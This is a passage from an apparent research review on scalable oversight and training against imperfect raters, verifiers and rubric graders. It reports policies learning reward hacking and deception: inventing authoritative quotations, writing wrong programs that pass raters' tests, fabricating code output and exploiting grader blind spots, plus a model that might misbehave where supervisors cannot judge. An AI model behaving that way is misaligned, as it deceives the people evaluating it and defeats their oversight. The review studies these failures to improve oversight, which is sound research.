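The last column covers only correct verdicts. The gains in the second and third rows are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

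The clearest evidence on whether people can check work they cannot do comes from a model, Gemini 3 Flash. It could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic made it much better at judging whether a stronger model had solved one. Most of the gain on the three successful pairs came from rejecting wrong answers. This matters for training because each wrong answer that passes teaches the policy to repeat the mistake.

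The gap in solving ability does not explain the pattern, since the two Qwen and gpt-oss pairs at the top of the table have almost the same gap, about nine points, but very different gains. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion and check less than it did without a critic.

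Elasky and colleagues also found that every debater checked answers more accurately than it produced them, with solve rates of 60% to 74% and checking accuracy of 76% to 91%. Such a gap is easy to produce, because a model that accepted all its own answers would have a checking accuracy equal to its solve rate, and any model that rejects more wrong answers than right ones will do better than that. The gap existed on all five pairs, including the two where debate failed, so a model's advantage at checking its own kind of answer does not guarantee a better label from a weaker judge.

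Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured only labels and did not train a policy on them.

### How the gap affects oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It rates both sides with Elo, the chess system in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result. Each side's rating in a particular game rises with its general ability, but stays flat while the player is too weak to play at all and again once it is too strong to improve.

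They then study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a game called Wargames. These rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger.

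A simplified example shows why the ease of checking matters. It assumes that game ratings rise one for one with general ability, that oversight succeeds only if every step does, and that the overseer at each step gets a rating bonus because checking is easier than doing. With no bonus, an overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting the gap into two steps lowers this to about 6%. With a bonus of 400 points, one step succeeds half the time and two steps together about 58%. If the gap then doubles to 800 points, the best number of steps gives about 33%. The bonus, which corresponds to Leike's principle, makes nested oversight worthwhile, but if it stays fixed, the success rate falls as the gap grows.

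These are results from games, in which success has a clear definition. Nobody has shown that supervision of real research follows the same curves.

### When experts can judge, but not often enough

Sometimes the judge is good enough but can give only a limited amount of feedback. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies this case, using a strong model in place of a scarce human expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B writes short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 grades them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 plans alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 grades the plans.

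Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treat this gain as the most that training can achieve, and measure how much of it methods that need fewer expert grades can recover. They replaced the expert with a proxy reward model about as capable as the policy. An untaught proxy recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores began to fall while the proxy's kept rising, which is over-optimization measured against the expert's opinion rather than correctness.

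Their remedy is to have the expert periodically write detailed comments on the policy's latest answers, retrain the proxy on those comments, and then continue training the policy. For plans, this recovered the whole gain with a tenth as many expert grades. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with as few as a twentieth of the grades, and all of it with a third. Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt recovered only about 35%. A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores over-optimized within 200 steps of every update, so the comments contained information that the scores did not.

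The result gives some support to the statistical claim, since training a reward model took far fewer expert judgements than training the policy directly. The comparison is imperfect because direct training used a new grade for every answer, including many from which the policy learned little. The result does show that fresh labels can correct a proxy that has drifted from a competent judge. Both policies were weaker than their expert, there were only one or two runs per method, and no one checked whether the expert was right.

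### Where training stops improving correctness

If the verification explanation is right, online training improves correctness as long as the verifier rewards good answers more than bad ones that look good. In his talk, Leike expects RLHF to start failing when AI systems take on tasks harder than people can reliably evaluate, because human judgement does not improve as AI does, though helping people evaluate would move that limit.

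Saunders and colleagues' results on misleading summaries can illustrate how much help with checking affects what a policy learns. Labelers passed a misleading summary 73% of the time when they worked alone and 55% of the time with critiques. Suppose that they pass a sound summary 65% of the time either way, that a policy starts out writing sound summaries 80% of the time and misleading ones 20%, and that its reward is the chance that a labeler passes the summary. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy writes sound summaries 64% of the time if the labelers are unaided and 92% of the time if they have critiques.

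In this example, training helps only if labelers reject misleading summaries more often than sound ones, which they reject 35% of the time. On the Elo curve, the improvement from 27% to 45% in catching flaws equals about 138 points. If the policy then became about 73 points better at hiding flaws while the critic stayed the same, labelers would catch only 35% and training would stop helping. This would happen sooner if the gap between the policy and its judges were larger.

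False alarms also bring forward the point at which training favors misleading summaries. If critiques made labelers reject half of the sound summaries, a misleading summary would again earn more reward than a sound one, and the assistance would have achieved nothing. The bugs that CriticGPT invents therefore matter as much for training as the real ones it catches.

Leike suggests assistance in levels, with each trained assistant helping people judge the next, harder kind of task. He admits that it is hard to know which level a task belongs to, and that a model might work this out before its supervisors do and misbehave on tasks they cannot judge. To measure the limit of what people can judge without relying on a better judge, he proposes adding a flaw to a real answer and giving reviewers either the original or the altered version at random, with and without assistance. This measures how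 often they find the flaw, even on tasks where nobody knows the full correct answer. For the results to predict what training would do, the added flaws have to resemble the ones a policy would learn to hide, and Leike would have a model as strong as the assistant write them.

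## Experiments with raters and verifiers that make mistakes

Planted flaws can show how much reviewers miss, but finding out what a policy learns from such reviewers requires training it against a faulty verifier and then scoring it with a better one.

### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this kind. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called it the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. They also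 scored the policies' answers with the gold model, but did not use those scores in training.

The proxy's score kept rising as training went on, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The stretch after the peak is over-optimization, in which approval rises while correctness falls. The gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where ln d equals a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7, and returns to its starting value at about 55. Larger proxies had a smaller b. If b were 0.4 instead, the score would peak at 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20.

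A KL penalty gave less protection than one might expect from Song and colleagues' theory. Like early stopping, it kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve its gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also show that ordinary noise would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, each extra point from the proxy brings 0.8 points of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to how the proxy scores answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

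Fresh labels should therefore help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new comparisons and training a new proxy in each of k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final gold score. In the example where b is 0.5, a policy at a KL divergence of 55 would gain nothing with a single proxy but about 5 points with four rounds. They derived the formula from the curve and did not test it.

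Offline training over-optimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's win rates as the gold score, that the same formula fits DPO and its relatives with half the error of a quadratic curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended the approach to a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their law predicts the gold score from the KL divergence and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

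In all this work, the judge at the top is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and that their own experiments leave this out.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues used human raters, so their experiments included real rating mistakes. In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, one of them correct. A 7-billion-parameter model chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 raters, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, the ten students had ten minutes to judge each program written by another 7-billion-parameter model.

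Wen and colleagues trained both models with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on the preferences of Chat Arena visitors. For programming, the policy received a reward if its program passed a problem's two simplest tests, which approximated how the students usually test programs. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the policies before and after training, without knowing which policy had written them.

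| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chat Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so the raters were not simply facing harder questions after training. In the first column, they ended up doing worse than chance.

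The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten students. Reduced effort was not the cause, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more varied tests. PPO itself was not the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

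The raters' comments and the models' answers suggest how the policies got wrong answers past the raters. Both the trained and untrained reading models invented evidence, but the trained one invented quotations and statistics that sounded authoritative, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a student typically tried, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled control flow and fewer helper functions, so students relied more on their tests and less on reading the code. In one case, the student accepted only the trained model's program, although it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

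### A failed replication

The reading result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code Wen and colleagues released cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. For 86% to 88% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no part of the passage. Such a policy can only guess and argue well, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

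They then corrected the setup for the Chat Arena reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full passage to both models, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

This replication covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. They found milder cuts in the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the limit may have pushed the policy towards dense code, which would explain why the students found it hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, so the rise in accepted wrong programs from 29.6% to 47.9% still stands, but its cause is less certain.

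In the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers with limited computing power also truncate their inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article.

Their second point is reasonable, since we are interested here in judges who cannot check the source. But in the original run, the policy could not find the answer either. Because Chandna and colleagues changed both together, nobody knows whether a policy that could find the answer would still learn to bluff a judge who cannot check it. Giving the full passage to the policy but not to the reward model would be more informative.

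Lang and colleagues' theory of raters with partial information predicts what could go wrong in that experiment. A rater who cannot see everything will overestimate some work and underestimate other work. Let J be a policy's average true score, E⁺ its average overestimate and E⁻ its average underestimate. The average score that training actually rewards is then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

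Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best by this measure but not by J must raise E⁺, lower E⁻ at the expense of the work, or do both, compared with a policy that is best by J and that the rater's view undervalues. They call the first deceptive inflation, as with the invented quotations. They call the second overjustification, where the policy spends effort on proving to the rater that it did well.

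### Errors that cancel out

Many developers now score answers with a program instead of a reward model, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while unit tests and language-model judges err more often by accepting wrong ones.

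Two 2026 papers argue that mistakes by raters and verifiers matter less than one might fear. In April, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using GRPO, which compares answers in groups. With a set probability, they deliberately inverted every test result for a whole group, so that failing programs counted as passing and vice versa. They scored the trained policies on 90 other problems with the correct tests.

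The untrained model scored at most 48.7 out of 100, and clean training raised the score to about 89. With 20% of the groups inverted, the policy finished within one point of clean training, and with 30% inverted, about two points below it. The score dropped substantially at 40%. The samples are small, and the confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

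Inverting a group reverses the direction in which it pushes the policy, but training tolerates some inverted groups because the average push still points the right way. If a fifth of groups are inverted, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60% of its normal strength. Errors in single answers did more harm because they change which answers in a group look best. With 10% of individual answers inverted, the policy's best score was 0.864, against 0.900 for clean training.

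Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. In single runs, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, so even in this setting, not every imperfect verifier was good enough. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the artificial errors change each time a problem recurs, so the experiment does not include persistent blind spots.

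### Errors tied to one style of answer

Suppose a policy answers half of its questions correctly, and 20% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong answers open with a confident summary. Verifier A passes every right answer and a random 20% of the wrong ones. Verifier B passes every right answer and every wrong answer that opens with a confident summary, so the two verifiers have the same error rates on a test set.

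A majority vote among eleven copies, like the earlier one among raters, cuts the share of wrong answers that pass to about 1% for A but leaves it at 20% for B. Real judges fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine frontier models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Training averages in a similar way, because the policy sees the results of thousands of verdicts. To verifier A, a wrong answer is worth 0.2 on average in any style, and a right answer is worth 1. Verifier B gives 1 to wrong answers that open with a confident summary and 0 to other wrong answers. If the KL penalty weight is 0.2, the best policies are as follows:

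| | Before training | Random errors (A) | Errors tied to style (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, ordinary question | 50% | 98% | 83% |
| Wrong answers that pass, ordinary question | 20% | 20% | 97% |
| Correct answers, hard question | 2% | 53% | 9% |

Verifier B's error rate starts at 20% and ends near 100%, because the policy learns to make the mistakes that the verifier accepts. Weakening the penalty helps with random errors, where the share of correct answers approaches 100% on both kinds of question. It doesn't help with errors tied to style, because right answers and confident wrong ones earn the same reward, so training doesn't change their proportions.

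The hard question, which the policy gets right only 2% of the time, is more worrying. Confident wrong answers to it outnumber right ones by almost ten to one before training, and they still do afterwards. Work beyond a rater's competence is likely to contain many questions like this.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction on sums with several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. Their models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Wrongly rejecting a whole class of right answers usually had a similar effect. When the verifier rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as before.

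Wrong acceptances did more damage. In some runs the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still reasoned mostly correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 86% with a correct verifier, 64% with "Certainly" and under 1% with "python". The collapse is larger than the calculation above allows, because the policy in that calculation keeps its right answers, while a real model can lose the skill as it learns the rewarded habit.

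Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the policy already uses the rewarded pattern and whether its answers with that pattern are better or worse than average. Frequent patterns led to collapse when they went with wrong answers and to a plateau when they went with right ones. The outcome in the earlier example of raters who reward polish depended on the same condition.

The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted how good the final policy would be. In another test by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer within a set margin above or below the right one, and the policy plateaued. They then accepted near misses on one side only. This halved the range of accepted mistakes and lowered the starting error rate, but the final policy was worse, probably because training now pushed its answers steadily in one direction.

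Occasional access to a correct verifier helped in some of these cases. With one every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required one every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. If this carries over to human raters, a few expert checks could keep training from stalling where the raters' shortcut is harmless, but many more would be needed where it conflicts with good work.

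A persistent error does no such harm if the policy cannot learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a natural case, in which the unit tests that come with coding problems accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy was trained on Python problems with such tests, the training reward rose by an extra 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.2, and the share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps. A missing test for one problem gives the policy nothing it can use on the next, unlike a word that earns the reward on every problem.

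### Language models that grade by rubric

Medical advice and legal analysis have no unit tests, so developers write a rubric (a list of criteria) for each question, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. These graders make natural errors, not ones planted by experimenters, so they are closer to human raters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. They used a panel of three frontier models from different companies as the better judge. They counted credit from the grader as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so their estimates are cautious.

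| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Newly earned credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Newly earned credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% throughout |
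| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark | Peak of 0.293 at step 200, then falling | 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

By step 450, the policy trained with the weak grader had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, while the weak grader's score for it was still rising. This is the same curve that Gao and colleagues found, here with a natural verifier. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits.

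The graders' mistakes followed a pattern that a policy can exploit. They gave credit when an answer met one half of a two-part criterion, when it only implied the required claim, or when it touched on the right topic without making the point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

Even with the strong grader, it was unclear whether the answers were better overall. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges who saw the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training improved completeness but reduced factual accuracy, relevance and concision. They link this to the rubrics, which mostly reward an answer for what it includes, so a perfect grader would have rewarded much the same behaviour.

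They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. The policy writes answers while it can read the rubric, and the sign is how much less likely those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. It doesn't measure flaws that the rubric leaves out.

The September paper, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), seems to disagree. It trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using 12 graders selected from 52, and scored the results with three frontier models. Training with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as the grader produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in the pool, at about 1% of the cost of frontier grading. An even cheaper grader produced 82% on average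 but only 46% on one set of medical questions.

A grader's agreement with the frontier judges did not reliably predict how good its policy would be. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken credits, of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B, grading a copy of itself, also scored about 0.76, but its policy ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that a grader identical to the policy has blind spots that the policy can easily reach.

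They picked the two cheap graders after seeing the results. They never trained a policy with a frontier judge because of the cost, so the comparison is with the best grader they could afford. The frontier judges may also share tendencies with the cheap graders. Two human experts checked 50 of one judge's verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

### How much of the disagreement remains

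Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these conflicts disappear when random errors are separated from errors that a policy can find and repeat. This seems right for the April paper and Egashira and colleagues. Both found that random errors mostly slow learning, and the April paper did not test the other kind.

The separation is not clean. In theory, a model can still learn from a verifier that makes random errors, as long as the verifier passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of rewards inverted, compared with 76% without errors, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% inverted. Random errors also lower the final score when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the general rule may partly reflect how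 Qwen models behave.

The May and September papers are harder to reconcile this way, because both used language-model graders whose errors a policy could exploit. Part of the explanation is that a cheap grader is not necessarily a weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader was an open model that Plesner and colleagues include among their 12 candidates. The September paper also reports policies that fell below their starting point with poor graders, in line with the May result.

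But a grader's accuracy before training cannot fully explain the quality of the policy it helps train. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel about 90% of the time, nearly as often as their strong grader. Yet in the September paper, training with it as the grader produced a clearly worse policy on the mixed medical questions than training with Gemma 4 26B did (0.37 against 0.45). Nobody has traced which of its errors were responsible. The September paper reports how good the policies were at the end, but not how the graders' mistakes changed during training, which Mahmoud and colleagues' measurements suggest one should track.

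So the error rate still matters, but it only roughly predicts whether training will help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. To find out whether judges between those figures, or any group of human raters, would improve a policy, a developer would have to train one and have someone more competent check the results.

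### The same mistaken labels, online and offline

These experiments provide little evidence on whether mistaken judgement hurts online training more than offline training. The RLVR studies and Wen and colleagues used only online training. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training, but with a golden model that was right by definition.

The closest offline experiment is in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), which used a small language model to imitate unreliable raters who supplied both example answers and comparisons. A policy trained to imitate the flawed examples became more accurate than the small model that wrote them. DPO on the flawed comparisons then did not improve the policy further, while DPO on comparisons from an accurate evaluator did. Gentle DPO hardly changed the policy, and stronger DPO over-optimized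 the noisy comparisons. Bad labels therefore affect offline training too, but without an online run on the same comparisons, we can't tell whether they affect online or offline training more.

A direct test would collect comparisons from hurried raters, use them to train one policy with DPO and another online through a reward model, and have both the hurried raters and untimed experts score the results. This would show whether the online policy wins with the raters but loses with the experts, as in the earlier polish example. A second pair of policies could be trained on labels with the same number of errors, placed at random, to check whether the pattern of errors, rather than their number, caused the difference.

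Experts would have to score each policy at many points in training, not only where their KL divergences are equal, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor common scale for different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than picking the best of many samples did for a similar gain. Wen and colleagues' reading task has hurried raters and known answers, so it could supply most of the materials if the policy can read the whole passage.

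## Experiments that train on checkable tasks and test on harder ones

Raters judge some tasks reliably and others badly, and a developer often knows roughly which are which. One way to train a policy beyond its raters' competence is to collect comparisons only on the tasks they can judge and let the reward model score answers to the rest. This approach needs no labels on the hard tasks, whereas debate and critiques are meant to improve those labels. Like the reward-generalization explanation of the online advantage, it assumes that reward models generalize better than policies to answers unlike those in the comparisons.

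### When sampling helps most

Tajwar and colleagues studied sampling against a fixed reward model on artificial tasks for which they knew the true reward. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the ideal answer was empty, and the starting model was unlikely to write it. In another, the best answers were about 203 tokens long, the dataset average, and the starting model already wrote answers of about that length. Policies that sampled new answers more frequently reached short answers faster on the first task, but the rate of sampling made almost no difference on the second.

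A third task also rewarded short answers but used different data. Tajwar and colleagues truncated 95% of the answers in the comparisons to random short lengths, so the data included good answers but did not resemble the starting model's output. Offline DPO stopped at an average length of 11.8 tokens, with a large spread between runs. DPO on the policy's own answers, ranked by the reward model, reached zero. PPO also samples from the policy but stopped at 15.8, so sampling from the policy did not guarantee an advantage over offline DPO when the training algorithm also changed.

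Sampling helped most where the starting model seldom gave the best answers, but Tajwar and colleagues say that, in practice, the comparisons still have to cover more than that model's usual answers. They did not vary the quality of the reward model, so their experiments do not show how it ranks answers unlike any it has seen.

A rule about length is also easy to extend. A reward model that learns "shorter is better" from answers of 50 to 200 tokens will still be right about a five-token answer, because the true reward follows the same rule at shorter lengths too. Few raters judge programs or essays by such a uniform standard.

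### Scores from a reward model and scores from a policy

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy generalizes as well as an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using the score that a DPO policy implies for each answer. They trained DPO policies and explicit reward models on the same comparisons, with three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each picked the answer the labeller had preferred.

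The reward model and the DPO score did equally well on new comparisons from the same dataset, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. The reward model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments on comparisons from other datasets. The DPO score was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The reward model also did better when only the prompts changed (from forum posts to news articles) and when only the source of the answers changed.

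Lin and colleagues then used each scorer for online training. A 2-billion-parameter model won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training and 10.1% after offline DPO. Two more rounds of DPO on the model's own answers raised this to 13.9% when the reward model labelled the answers, but only to 11.1% when the DPO policy's implied score was used to label them. The reward model and the DPO policy had learned from the same comparisons, so the difference came from how well each generalized to new prompts and answers.

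This supports the explanation more directly than the best-of-N comparisons by Swamy and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues found no difference between the scorers on familiar data. But the new data differed in topic, source or author, and people or GPT-4 could still judge all of it. Lin and colleagues list code and reasoning among the tasks they did not cover, and those are the tasks raters most often lack the competence to judge.

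### What has to carry over

Training past the raters works only if a reward model fitted where they are right stays right where they are not. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what "stays right" requires. Let P be the starting probabilities of giving a correct or a wrong answer to a hard question, P′ the probabilities after training, and r the reward model's score. Then

$$\frac{P'(\text{correct})}{P'(\text{wrong})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{wrong}\right]}$$

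where the averages run over the starting model's answers. The policy improves only if the last fraction is above one.

Good ranking on hard questions does not guarantee this. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are correct and each correct answer scores 1, while 70% of the wrong answers score 0 and 30% score 2. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 70% of the time. With β at 2, training raises the share of correct answers slightly, to 52%. With β at 0.5, the share falls to 30% because the policy concentrates on the wrong answers that score 2. In this example, such over-optimization pushes the share below its starting 50% when β is below about 1.2.

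A test of whether reward models generalize to harder tasks therefore involves both measuring how accurately the reward model judges the harder answers and training a policy against it. Most experiments only measure accuracy.

### Weak labels for a strong model

The best-known experiments are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human rater and a much larger one in place of a future system. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance.

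Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 70% with weak labels, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A strong model that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

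Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, using versions of GPT-4 that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR from simple fine-tuning | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 public language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap, with a loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
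| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30% to 40%, with extra training on the text and stopping at the best moment |

The setting in the last row is the closest to RLHF and had the weakest result. With a weak model at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a PGR of 10% means the strong model reaches only 62%. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

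They do not know why reward modelling did so badly, but they report two clues. Where the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy was highest added about 5 points to the PGR, although finding that point requires the correct labels. Training the strong model to predict the text of the dialogues and answers, without the preferences, added another 10 to 20 points. This suggests the strong model had not been representing what makes an answer preferable very prominently. However, some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the strong model extra help.

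The "correct" labels in this setting were themselves human preferences, so the experiment measured how well a strong model could recover those preferences from a small model's imitation of them. Even a perfect PGR would have left any mistakes that the human raters shared. Burns and colleagues left training a policy against the reward models for future work.

Later theory finds similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the strong model's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) and excessive training on the weak model's labels. For regression tasks, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount by which they disagree. If the weak model's error is 0.5 and the disagreement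 is 0.2 on the same scale, the strong model's error is at most 0.3. A developer can measure the disagreement without knowing any right answers, but cannot use it to check the assumptions.

### Good labels on easy mathematics

Burns and colleagues gave the strong model flawed labels at every level of difficulty. A developer who knows which tasks raters can handle can instead use good labels on those tasks and none on the others. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They gave their models solutions to the problems at levels 1 to 3 but only the questions at levels 4 and 5.

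Reward models were trained on the easy levels to predict whether a whole solution was correct, whether each step was correct, or both. They then scored new solutions at every level. Choosing among many solutions by these scores worked better than a majority vote, especially on the hard problems. Choosing this way from 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy answered 52.5% of a 500-problem test set correctly. The best majority vote, over 256 solutions from a policy trained to imitate solutions from all five levels, answered 46.4% correctly. Part of that difference may come from the larger number of solutions.

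Sun and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models, which Burns and colleagues did not do. Their 7-billion-parameter policy scored 34.0% with one solution per problem. The best 7-billion-parameter policy trained only to imitate solutions scored 31.4%, although it had seen solutions at all five levels. They also report that training supervised only on the easy levels could beat reinforcement learning in which a program checked the final answer on all five levels.

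That last result seems odd, since the program never made the kind of mistake a reward model makes. Sun and colleagues point to their reward model's step-by-step guidance. A program that checks only the final answer gives zero both to a solution with one slip near the end and to nonsense. A model that scores individual steps rewards the sound part of the work, and it can do this on hard problems if their solutions consist largely of steps like those in easy ones. That is plausible for competition mathematics, but less plausible for a long program whose parts all work but interact badly.

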